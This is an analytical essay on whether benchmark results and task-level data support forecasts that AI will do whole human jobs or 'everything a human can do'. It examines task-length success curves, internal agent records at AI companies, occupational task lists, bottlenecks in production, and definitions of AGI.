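Mertens and colleagues call this projection an upper bound because growth in computing power or improvements in algorithms may slow. They observed only about 15 months of progress and extended it for more than four years. The projection also covers only text-based tasks that passed the filter. Anyone who cites it as "AI will do 90% of work by 2030" is extrapolating to other tasks as well as over time, and the survey supports only the extrapolation over time.

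### How the slope changes the forecast

In the MIT data, success hardly depends on how long a task takes. Each tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27, which is a drop of about 6.6 percentage points from a success rate of 60%. On METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's log-odds of success fall by 0.41 with each doubling in length. That is about 1.35 per tenfold increase, five times the drop in the MIT data.

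If the curve of success against task length is steep, a model nearly always succeeds on short tasks and nearly always fails on long ones, with a narrow range of lengths in between. As models improve, this range moves towards longer tasks, and people who do those tasks may see AI go quickly from useless to reliable. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. If the curve is flat, an improvement raises success on tasks of every length by a similar amount, which they call a rising tide.

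The slope also determines how much the time horizon grows when a model improves. For example, a gain of 0.27 in log-odds would raise a model's success rate on a task from 50% to about 57%. That gain would make its 50% horizon 10 times longer on the MIT curve but only about 1.6 times longer on the METR curve.

| | METR's tasks (Claude Opus 4.5) | MIT survey (all models) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds per tenfold increase in length | 1.35 | 0.27 |
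| Success on a task ten times longer than the 50% horizon | 21% | 43% |
| Effect of a 0.27 gain in log-odds on the 50% horizon | 1.6 times longer | 10 times longer |
| 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | about 11 | about 140,000 |

The last row shows that horizons stop being useful when the curve is very flat. The curve for all the models in the MIT survey crosses 50% at about 100 hours and 80% at under three seconds. Neither figure gives a good idea of what the models can do. It is much more informative to say that they score around 60% on most tasks, whatever their length.

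Comparing doubling times can be equally misleading. Mertens and colleagues report that the length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which they place at the upper end of existing estimates. But on such a flat curve, each doubling is a very small improvement, and four and a half doublings a year add only about 0.36 to the log-odds of success on a given task. METR's original trend doubled every 207 days, which adds about 0.7 a year on Opus 4.5's curve. By this measure, progress was about twice as fast on METR's tasks, even though the doubling time was much longer.

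In OpenAI's figures for its own researchers, agents' success on real tasks falls with task length about as steeply as it does on METR's tasks. This is evidence against the view that success curves are steep on artificial tests but flat at work.

The kind of work is a more likely explanation. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope depends on how many steps of a task rely on earlier steps. A program fails if one essential part fails, so longer programs have more chances to fail. The sections of a long memo may hardly depend on one another, and a manager can accept the memo even if one section is weak. The slopes also differed between groups of occupations. In roughly half of the groups, the fall was between 0.14 and 0.39 per tenfold increase in length, and in the rest it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

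The method may also flatten the MIT curve. METR timed people on most of its tasks, while the MIT team relied on workers' estimates, and random errors in those estimates would mix long tasks with short ones. These errors alone can't easily explain the whole difference, because they would have to account for roughly four-fifths of the variation in the reported times to reduce a slope of 1.35 to 0.27. Raters might also miss more mistakes in longer outputs, which would hide some failures on long tasks.

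Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length, with slopes of 0.28 and 0.27. Large models had their greatest advantage over small ones on short tasks, so their curve was steeper (0.32 against 0.23). Forecasters who expect progress to come mainly from larger models should therefore expect smaller gains on long tasks than those who expect progress to resemble the overall improvement from older to newer models.

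### AI agents inside OpenAI and Google

Records of AI at work avoid one coverage problem because the tasks are real. OpenAI has published such records for its research organisation, which includes people who build infrastructure and manage projects.

In its September post, OpenAI describes using an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had done what researchers asked. The company grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention.

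The November report's figures for October (46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% for longer ones) are for agents working on their own. The success rate is considerably higher when successes with human help are included. If more than half of the successes on the longer tasks still involved an intervention in October, the overall success rate on those tasks would have been over 70%. METR's time horizons are measured without such help, so they should be compared with the rates for agents working alone.

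The average also hides large differences between kinds of work:

| Work at OpenAI | Agents' success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication, as a category | 69% |
| Analysis, as a category | 58% |
| Research infrastructure, as a category | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
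| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

The rates for technical questions and for building environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The category figures, which cover August to October, come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

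All of this work is at one AI company, and most of it involves computers and code, which METR's tasks are supposed to cover. Even so, the gap between monitoring a training run and launching one would be hard to predict from a benchmark score.

OpenAI's records also have a coverage problem, because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports the company's warning that changes in this choice may explain part of the improvement. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If researchers raised the share of easy tasks from 5% to about 43%, the overall success rate would double from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

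A shift of that size seems unlikely, and the tasks may instead have become harder. OpenAI's September post says that researchers increasingly delegated higher-level work and tasks with longer horizons. If they also gave agents harder tasks of the same length, the success rates would understate the improvement. Separating improvements in the agents from changes in the tasks requires giving old and new agents the same tasks, as a benchmark does.

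Agents with a low success rate can still be useful. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Checking the agents' work still takes effort because, according to TechRadar, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct.

In OpenAI's September analysis, high-level research planning made up a very small share of what agents wrote, so their success on delegated tasks is weak evidence of whether they could decide what to work on.

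Google's safety report for its latest leading model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), similarly finds that AI is automating some components of AI research and development while humans remain involved. It reports no significant acceleration overall. Automating a component doesn't necessarily speed up the whole process, because work can pile up at any step that still needs a person.

### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

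Naam argues, using data from OpenAI and Google, that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. He compares the time horizons implied by the companies' internal data with those a benchmark would suggest for the same models. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. The ratios for the *AI 2027* scenario are 111 and 114.

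Naam estimated the benchmark horizons in this comparison from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index; METR did not measure them. He also makes a less direct comparison, using an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the most capable AI on 1 September. He reports that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If he used the same 12 minutes to calculate his ratio of 33, the matching benchmark horizon is about 6.6 hours.

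METR's measured horizon at 80% success was about 3 hours in April, 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. A fair ratio would probably be higher, because OpenAI was using newer models by October. But the size of the gap depends heavily on which estimate is used for the benchmark.

Naam considers the objection that the index may not be the ideal measure. An error in a model's index score is unlikely to account for the whole gap. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion between their capability scale and METR's horizons, in which a factor of 33 corresponds to 0.95 units of capability, nearly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The conversion could be off by more, because it relies on models with horizons of a few hours at most.

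Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which thezvi discusses, gives this some support. But a lead can't explain Naam's ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare each company's models with estimates for those same models. A lead could mean that agents do better on real work at Anthropic than at the other two companies, but to be 33 times ahead, Anthropic would need a lead of five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling.

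The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. METR checked that at least one person had completed each task in its suite, but nobody checks this before a researcher gives a task to an agent. A researcher might ask for a bug fix when the fault is in broken hardware, or for a speed-up that the method doesn't allow. No agent or person can complete such a task, however capable they are.

Even a modest share of impossible tasks would greatly lower the measured 80% horizon. A curve through OpenAI's two October success rates gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. If 15% of the tasks of each length were impossible, the success rates on the remaining tasks would be 54% and 41%, and their 80% horizon would be about 34 minutes. If 30% were impossible, the horizon would be about 78 minutes. These corrections would reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to about 16 in the first case and about 7 in the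 second.

Impossible requests are part of real work, and a good employee recognises them. If the comparison includes them, it should give agents credit for reporting that a task can't be done. It should also count impossible tasks as failures for people, which would lower people's horizons too.

How the human times were estimated may matter just as much. METR's horizons correspond to the time a newcomer would need, and on METR's own software newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, the same task would count as much shorter in OpenAI's data than in METR's. Adjusting for this would cut a ratio of 33 to between 2 and 7. This difference and some impossible tasks could together explain the whole gap, but nobody has measured whether they do.

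So the ratio of 33 is weak evidence that models are much less capable at real work than on METR's tasks. It is better evidence against a common use of METR's chart, in which a researcher reads "six hours at 80% success" and expects an agent to be that reliable on work that would take the researcher six hours. The agent will probably succeed less often than that.

Naam also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. The horizon at 50% success may have grown much faster. A curve through OpenAI's success rates for the two groups of longer tasks gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours and 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Both 80% figures require extending the curves to tasks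 much shorter than two hours, so they are less certain than the 50% figures. But if they are roughly right, agents at OpenAI have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

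## From single tasks to whole jobs

Suppose a benchmark contained every task in an accountant's job description, with none of them simplified, and an AI system did well on each one. According to premise 7 of the extrapolation argument, that system could do the accountant's job. Whether this is true depends on how well a list of tasks describes a job, and on what happens when someone has to do all the tasks together.

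### Jobs as lists of tasks

Economists have treated jobs as bundles of tasks since a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. This makes sense because a new technology rarely takes over a whole job at once. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* that the shift away from routine work in the US between 1960 and 1998 happened overwhelmingly within occupations, so counting only job titles would have missed most of it.

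The list usually comes from O\*NET, the catalogue that Mertens and colleagues used for their survey. It divides 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks. Researchers have used it to estimate how many jobs could move abroad or be done from home, according to *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025). O\*NET's *Task Ratings* give the importance, relevance and frequency of each task for 894 occupations. Workers rate importance on a five-point scale, with hardly any guidance on what "importance" means, and choose one of seven frequencies, from yearly or less to hourly or more. A task is "core" if at least 67% of workers call it relevant and its average importance is at least 3, and "supplemental" otherwise. O\*NET does not record how long tasks take or the order in which they are done.

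Exposure studies turn this list into a share of work. The best-known one, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), rates tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs without making the result worse. Human annotators and GPT-4 labeled each task E0 for no, E1 for yes with the model alone, or E2 for yes with extra software built around the model. The main measure counts an E1 task fully and an E2 task as half, and gives core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones.

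An occupation might have four core tasks and two supplemental ones. If two core tasks are E1, a third is E2 and everything else is E0, the exposed weight is 2.5 out of 5, so the occupation is 50% exposed. Counting E2 tasks as zero would give 40%, and counting them fully would give 60%.

By the main measure, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The 19% figure depends heavily on how E2 tasks are counted. By the human annotators' labels, it is 3% without the extra software and 49% if E2 tasks count fully.

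A task counts as exposed if a person with AI finishes it in half the time. That person may still be doing part of the work, so none of these figures is the share of jobs that AI can do. Unlike benchmark results, which record what a model did, the exposure labels are judgments about what a model could do. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication by Yin and colleagues, who had three newer models apply the same rules and found a 3.6-fold divergence in average exposure.

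### How much of the day a task takes

Importance ratings and core labels are poor measures of how much time workers spend on a task. Barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilising their instruments as highly important, but they presumably spend far more of the day cutting hair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues find that the core label explains only 1.3% of the variation in their estimates of the time spent on each task.

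To make these estimates, they multiplied how often workers do a task by how long it takes each time. The frequencies came from O\*NET. They first asked a language model for the durations directly, but its answers added up to more hours than people work. So for every pair of tasks in an occupation, they had the model judge only which one takes longer. A program then searched for durations that would fit the ranking and fill a seven-hour day.

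Using time instead of core labels changes some occupations beyond recognition:

| Occupation | Exposed share of tasks | Exposed share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | about 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

A language model can help a massage therapist with treatment plans and records, but these take up little of the day. Actuaries spend most of their time on calculation and analysis, and relatively little on negotiating terms or testifying before public agencies. Weighting tasks by the time they take lowers exposure for most occupations but raises it for the most exposed. It also changes which occupations rank among the 25 most exposed. Eleven drop out, nine of them clerical or customer-service jobs, and their replacements include actuaries, statisticians and economists.

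The time shares are rough. For 64% of occupations, the program could find a solution only after the researchers dropped part of the model's ranking, and people with the same job title divide their days differently. Still, in a check with 10 or 11 workers from each of five occupations, the estimated order of task lengths agreed with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical worker's own ranking did.

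Better time weights would improve estimates of how much work AI affects, but they can't fix the problem with premise 7. Airline pilots spend very little time on emergencies, yet a system that can't handle an engine failure can't do the pilot's job, however high its average score.

### When one failure spoils the result

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer described production in which one failed step can ruin the whole product. He named his model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb apply the idea to AI by multiplying the quality of a worker's tasks instead of adding it up. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, illustrates the problem with a cook who follows most of the recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

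Suppose a job consists of 20 linked tasks, and a system does each one correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the chance that the whole job comes out right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

To succeed at the whole job 95% of the time, the system would have to get each task right about 99.7% of the time. But small gains on single tasks can also have large effects. Going from 95% to 99% on each task raises success on the whole job from 36% to 82%. A forecaster could reasonably expect AI to go from failing at a job to mostly managing it while its benchmark scores hardly move.

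The 36% figure assumes that errors are independent. If they all occurred in the same attempts at the job, the whole job would succeed 95% of the time, and if no two ever occurred in the same attempt, every attempt would contain an error. The figure also assumes that every task is essential, which is too strict for work whose parts hardly depend on one another, such as a long memo.

The third assumption is that nobody corrects errors. If a checker fixed nine out of ten, the whole job would succeed about 90% of the time. One retry after each failure would instead give 95%, provided the system could tell that it had failed and the second attempt was independent of the first. Assuming independence is optimistic, because AI failures tend to recur on the same tasks. If half the errors recurred on every attempt, even unlimited retries would raise the success rate only to 60%.

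It also matters where people check the AI's work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can give AI several steps in a row and have a person check only the last one. In one example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the middle three steps, and the data scientist would read only the draft.

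In the 20-task example, checking every task and repeating the failures takes about 21 checks on average. Checking only the final result, and starting over whenever it's wrong, takes fewer than three. The system then does more than twice as much work, but its time may cost much less than the checker's. Checking only at the end saves the checker time if checking the final result takes no longer than checking one task, and if the errors are visible in that result. If the success rate per task were below about 85%, checking every task would take fewer checks.

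Demirer, Horton and colleagues conclude that a firm may hand AI a step that a person does better, because stopping for the person would cost more than the occasional failure. Consistent with this, their data show that AI does neighbouring steps far more often than expected by chance, and does less of the work where the steps it is suited to are scattered. They took the order of the steps from business processes documented by practitioners, and separately had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order.

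The usual exposure scores leave all this out. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) partly corrects for it by giving each task the score of its least automatable activity. A task with four activities that AI can do and one that it can't scores 0 instead of 80%. But the method still uses a weighted average to combine tasks into an occupation's score, so one task that AI can't do lowers that score by only a few points.

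### Work that is missing from the list

An accountant may notice that a client's new van appears in the accounts but not on the insurance bill, and decide to phone about it before finishing the tax return. A task list could include the phone call and the return, but it probably wouldn't include noticing the problem or choosing to deal with it first. Lund and colleagues call this the "connective tissue" between tasks. Eloundou and colleagues raise the same worry about their own study, and concede that their results would be largely invalid if task lists described most work poorly.

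Somebody also has to take responsibility for the result. This takes ability, because the accountant has to explain a decision months later, defend it to a tax inspector and correct it if it was wrong. It also involves legal status, such as holding a licence or being liable for damages. Only the ability matters for premise 7, since a machine could be capable of the work even if the law requires a human signature.

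A defender of the premise can fairly reply that choosing, linking and explaining are just more tasks, which researchers should add to the list and test. O\*NET already includes planning and collaboration for some occupations. This reply makes the problem one of testing rather than principle. But "decide what matters most today" is hard to test separately, because the right answer depends on everything else going on in the office.

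Some skills are missing because the people who have them can't describe them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that we can know more than we can tell. An experienced nurse, for example, may see that a patient is getting worse before she can say why. Autor used this observation to explain why computers had taken over only some kinds of work. Programmers had to write explicit rules, and they couldn't do that for skills nobody could explain.

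Modern AI considerably weakens that argument because it learns from examples. Nobody had to write down the rules for recognising a face or writing a decent paragraph. Tacit skill is now a barrier mainly where it leaves few examples to learn from, such as when the nurse makes a judgment but never records it in the patient's notes.

Tacit skill remains a problem for anyone writing a task list, because workers can't list what they can't put into words. In the replication that Lund and colleagues describe, the models disagreed most about supervisors and about occupations that combine mental and physical work, and agreed more about purely physical or purely verbal work. Short descriptions probably leave out the most about supervisory and mixed jobs, although disagreement between models doesn't prove that those jobs involve tacit skill.

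### The last tenth of the job

In May 2026, Dario Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. Gans starts from this remark in *The Last Ten Per Cent* and discusses what happens to the work that remains.

If tasks that fill 90% of working time become instant, and the rest still needs a person, output per worker can rise at most tenfold. Out of an eight-hour day, 48 minutes of work remain for each day's worth of output, so a worker who does nothing else can produce ten days' worth in a day. In general, if AI speeds up a share *s* of working time by a factor *k*, output per worker rises by a factor of

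1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Making *k* infinite gives the upper limit, 1 / (1 − *s*). For actuaries, the limit is 1.6 if *s* is the exposed share of tasks and about 9 if it is the exposed share of time, so the choice of weights can determine whether AI's potential effect looks modest or very large.

In practice, the gain is likely to be well below the limit. If AI only halves the time for that 90%, which is enough for the tasks to count as "exposed", output rises by a factor of 1.8. If AI does the tasks instantly but a person needs a tenth of the old time to check them, output rises about fivefold.

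The tenfold limit depends on each unit of output needing as much of the remaining work as before. A firm that reorganised the job to halve that work could reach twentyfold. Workers might also use the time they save to do the remaining tasks better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism. A lawyer freed from reviewing documents, for instance, could spend longer on strategy. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes a related point from Autor in 2015, that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

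The limit on output per worker doesn't protect anyone's job. If customers want no more of the product than before, a tenfold gain lets one worker do the work of ten. If AI later learns to do the last tenth of the job, the limit disappears.

### More code, slightly more software

Software development is a good place to compare faster tasks with finished products, because developers leave records at every stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many current developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

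The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. These are the estimated effects of using all three:

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
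| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each step towards something a customer could use. The number of new apps released has also risen since mid-2025 in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

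Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the shrinking gain to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This number measures how well more of one input can make up for a lack of the other, and anything below 1 means that it does so poorly. Suppose that 1% more code initially gives 0.9% more finished software. With an elasticity of 0.25 and no extra human effort at the later stage, even an unlimited supply of code would only slightly more than double the output:

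(1 − 0.9)^(−1/3) ≈ 2.2.

This is far below tenfold because the calculation keeps the human effort at the later stage fixed. In the earlier example, workers moved all the time they saved into the remaining tasks. Real developers presumably move some of the saved time.

The pattern has other possible explanations. AI tends to write long-winded code, so 17 times as many lines may contain much less than 17 times as much useful work. A developer with one finished app may also have no reason to release new versions more often. The study covers mainly public projects, so it misses most software that companies build for their own use. It also measures quality only indirectly. Its matching and placebo tests make the estimates more credible, but the developers still chose when to adopt the tools.

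Other estimates of the gain in coding itself are much lower. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* describes a study that used a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions in the work of 160,000 GitHub developers. AI wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions in the US, but this raised code contributions by only 3.6%, and experienced programmers got nearly all the benefit. The 3.6% figure is for output as a whole, while Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured the effect on developers who adopted the tools, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The study also counted contributions, not finished software. A 2025 randomised trial by Becker and colleagues found that AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive, though the tools have improved a great deal since.

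Some economic forecasts already allow for bottlenecks. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects growth, assumes that tasks done by AI and tasks done by people complement each other. It represents this with a single constant, an approach its developers consider quite simplified.

### When firms redesign the job

The most practical reply to all these objections is that AI doesn't have to copy a human job to replace it. Employers group tasks into jobs to suit people, who take time to train and lose information when they hand work over. A firm that uses AI can group the tasks differently, remove the ones that were needed only because people did the work, and standardise the ones that are hard for AI.

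Gans gives the example of a radiologist who reads images and advises other doctors. If AI reads the images, the hospital could combine the advising with oversight of the AI, or give those two tasks to different specialists. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), he adds that AI can change how firms group tasks without automating any of them, by reducing the information lost in handovers. Rules that protect a senior job can also eliminate the junior role that used to include the automated task.

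Demirer, Horton and colleagues distinguish the short run, when a firm fits AI into existing jobs, from the long run, when it also redesigns the jobs. Their model predicts that better AI may change little for a while and then suddenly make a whole new arrangement of jobs worthwhile. The modest rise in software releases is therefore weak evidence about what will happen after firms reorganise. The model doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

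Redesigning the job can let AI replace accountants before it can do everything they do, but this doesn't support premise 7. Suppose a firm makes its clients photograph every receipt, so that nobody has to reconstruct a year's spending from incomplete receipts. The firm may then need fewer accountants, but its AI is no better at reconstructing the spending. Such changes can support a forecast about employment, but not a forecast that AI will be able to do everything a human can do.

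For the same reason, employment figures are a poor test of what AI can do. A system might be able to do a whole job that the law reserves for people, and a company might replace its staff with a system that does the job worse but costs much less. Even the GitHub results reflect both capability and adoption. Developers may review AI-written code because the AI can't be trusted to review it, or because their team hasn't changed its rules.

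A more direct test would be to give AI systems whole pieces of work and judge only the result. The Remote Labor Index, which Lund and colleagues describe, does this with remote work from real professional settings. When it came out in 2025, the best agents completed 2.5% of the work acceptably. That figure is too old to be a good guide to current systems. A complete project is also much smaller than a job, because the agent gets a brief from someone who has already found the client, agreed on what they want and decided that the project is worth doing.

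## What "everything a human can do" would include

In an earlier version of his prediction about Nobel-level AI, quoted in Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, Dario Amodei said that AI able to do "everything a human can do" would arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was probably thinking of laboratory work rather than childcare. Forecasters who use the phrase seldom say what it covers. Premise 8 of the extrapolation argument is that it covers nothing important outside paid work.

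### Five readings

The phrase could refer to any of these:

1. Computer work: every task that someone gets paid to do at a computer.
2. Paid work: every task that someone gets paid to do, including physical ones.
3. Checkable tasks: every task, paid or not, with a result that someone can check.
4. Learning: the capacity to pick up new tasks, including ones that don't exist yet.
5. The whole of life: everything people do and undergo, including bodily action, relationships and experience.

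The readings can't be ordered from narrow to broad, because solving a crossword is checkable but unpaid, while comforting a patient is paid but hard to check. Learning differs from the other readings because it concerns how a system comes to do a task. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the questions "can it do X" and "can it learn to do X".

Premise 8 is trivially true if "everything" means computer work or paid work, and plainly false if it means the whole of life. Learning is a less clear case. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which introduced the test of complete remote-work projects, argues that an AI that automated all current remote work, without overfitting to it, would probably have many of people's general mental skills and could then take on new jobs as they arose. This is plausible, but it wouldn't show that the AI could also do things that nobody pays for. The index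 also leaves out some common kinds of remote work, such as projects that require talking to the client, so even a score of 100% wouldn't establish that an AI could do all remote work.

### Which reading the definitions of AGI use

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) collects several definitions of AGI, and Sarma and colleagues list others that forecasters use.

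| Definition | Closest reading |
|---|---|
| Automating almost all remote cognitive work (some forecasters) | Computer work |
| Outperforming people at "most economically valuable work" (OpenAI) | Paid work |
| Doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers (expert surveys) | Paid work |
| Doing "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" (Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind) | Checkable tasks, if mental |
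| Matching a well-educated adult's mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Checkable tasks, if mental |
| Acquiring new skills efficiently (François Chollet) | Learning |

None of these definitions covers the whole of life. The ones about mental abilities include unpaid activities, such as helping a friend choose a career, but anyone who applies these definitions has to be able to judge the results. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its "actuators or sensors".

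Some definitions combine readings. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a well-known proposal by Morris and colleagues, who look at how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. They count learning new skills as part of generality. They don't require consciousness or physical abilities, though they say physical abilities make a system more general.

The choice of wording can move a forecast by decades. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that in expert surveys, machines are expected to beat workers at every task by 2047, but full automation of labour doesn't reach even odds until 2116. A machine that beat people at every task would seem able to fill every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that the experts thought of a job as more than its tasks, or that their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

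The same paper uses several definitions of AGI to test the claim that current AI already qualifies because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on learning or on a profile of mental abilities did not, and economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers. A single author did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, but the results differ because the definitions measure different things, not because of fine judgments in the scoring.

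### The museum of everything

In a 1974 children's book, the Sesame Street character Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains "everything in the whole wide world". He walks through the Carrot Room, the Tall Hall and a room for things you find on a wall. When he thinks he has seen it all, he opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare this museum to benchmarks that claim to measure general abilities. Their main examples are ImageNet and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of language tests with a harder successor called SuperGLUE. They set AGI aside and discuss narrower claims, such as that a system understands language. Their argument goes roughly like this:

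1. People treat a high score as progress towards an ability that works in any context. In January 2021, Microsoft called its model's better-than-human result on SuperGLUE an important milestone toward general AI.
2. Such an ability applies to an unlimited range of situations. Understanding language, for instance, takes knowledge of the world, which is open-ended.
3. A benchmark is a finite set of examples from particular places and times. GLUE is in English. An analysis of the 2011 version of ImageNet traced 45% of its images to the United States and only 1% to China.
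4. A finite set might still represent the ability if its makers chose the tasks systematically, for example from a theory of the ability. These makers mostly used what was available. ImageNet took its categories from an existing database of English words, and they range from single dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". GLUE's makers collected 30 proposals from colleagues and filtered them largely for practical reasons, such as licensing.
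5. A bigger benchmark has the same problem, because a museum with more rooms still has an outside.
6. A score therefore supports claims about the tested tasks in their context, but not about the general ability.

The argument depends most on step 4, because finite samples often represent something much larger. A poll of 1,000 voters can represent millions because the pollster has a register, or some other way to give every voter a known chance of being picked. Nobody has a register of the situations in which people use language, let alone of everything people can do.

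Researchers could sample human activities instead of listing them all, much as biologists sample the insects in a forest by searching random patches of ground. They could phone people at random moments and ask what they are doing, which would turn up plenty of activities that O\*NET omits. This would be much better than relying on existing collections of tasks, but it would miss many things that people can do but rarely do, such as delivering a baby in a taxi. The researchers would also have to turn each activity, such as "arguing with my sister about our mother's care", into a task with a scoring rule.

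Raji and colleagues wrote before today's language models, which have improved on many tasks outside the old benchmarks. Someone who relied on their argument in 2021 might have expected too little of AI. But researchers learned of those improvements by testing models on the tasks themselves, and couldn't have learned of them from a SuperGLUE score.

Raji and colleagues would reserve benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks. For broader questions, they recommend methods such as analysing errors, writing tests to expose weaknesses, and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

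### The missing inventory

The Second Thoughts essay raises a similar problem about forecasting. It argues that people predict AI that can do everything people do, yet nobody in the field has bothered to describe what that includes. Its author began an inventory with help from people at AI laboratories, companies and a university.

One entry is planning a child's summer. The planner has to find out what the child likes, which camps have places, and when friends, relatives and other caregivers are free. The planner also has to decide whom to ask, when to follow up and when to make an assumption, while tracking hundreds of constraints. Another entry is working as a support specialist at a software company, which requires learning the product's faults as they appear and judging when to ask a colleague for help. The group broadly agreed that learning and memory would be among the last barriers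 to AI that exceeds human abilities.

O\*NET is already a large inventory, so the complaint that none exists is too strong. But O\*NET covers only paid work, and the essay mostly does too. The essay's list of occupations leaves out jobs with a substantial physical component, and its author expects to have missed others. Some of the essay's evidence about which tasks are hard for AI dates from January 2025 and is probably obsolete, but the lack of a complete inventory doesn't depend on that evidence.

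In a comment on the essay, a mathematician objects to its contrast between hard mathematics and everyday judgment. A person who proved a major conjecture would have shown judgment, memory and creativity. But an AI might prove it by a different route, and readers couldn't tell from the proof alone whether the AI had those abilities.

Another reader thinks an inventory of tasks and outputs would miss the most human part, deciding what things are worth. People decide, for example, whether a degree justifies its tuition or which of two painters is better. Such decisions are hard to benchmark because two people can decide differently without either failing.

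### Averaging over every environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turn this into a formula. They include every environment a computer could simulate, so they don't need an inventory of tasks.

An agent, which could be a person, a dog or a program, acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards. Chess is one environment, and guessing the result of coin tosses is another. Let *V*(*π*, *μ*) be the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

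*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over all the environments. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

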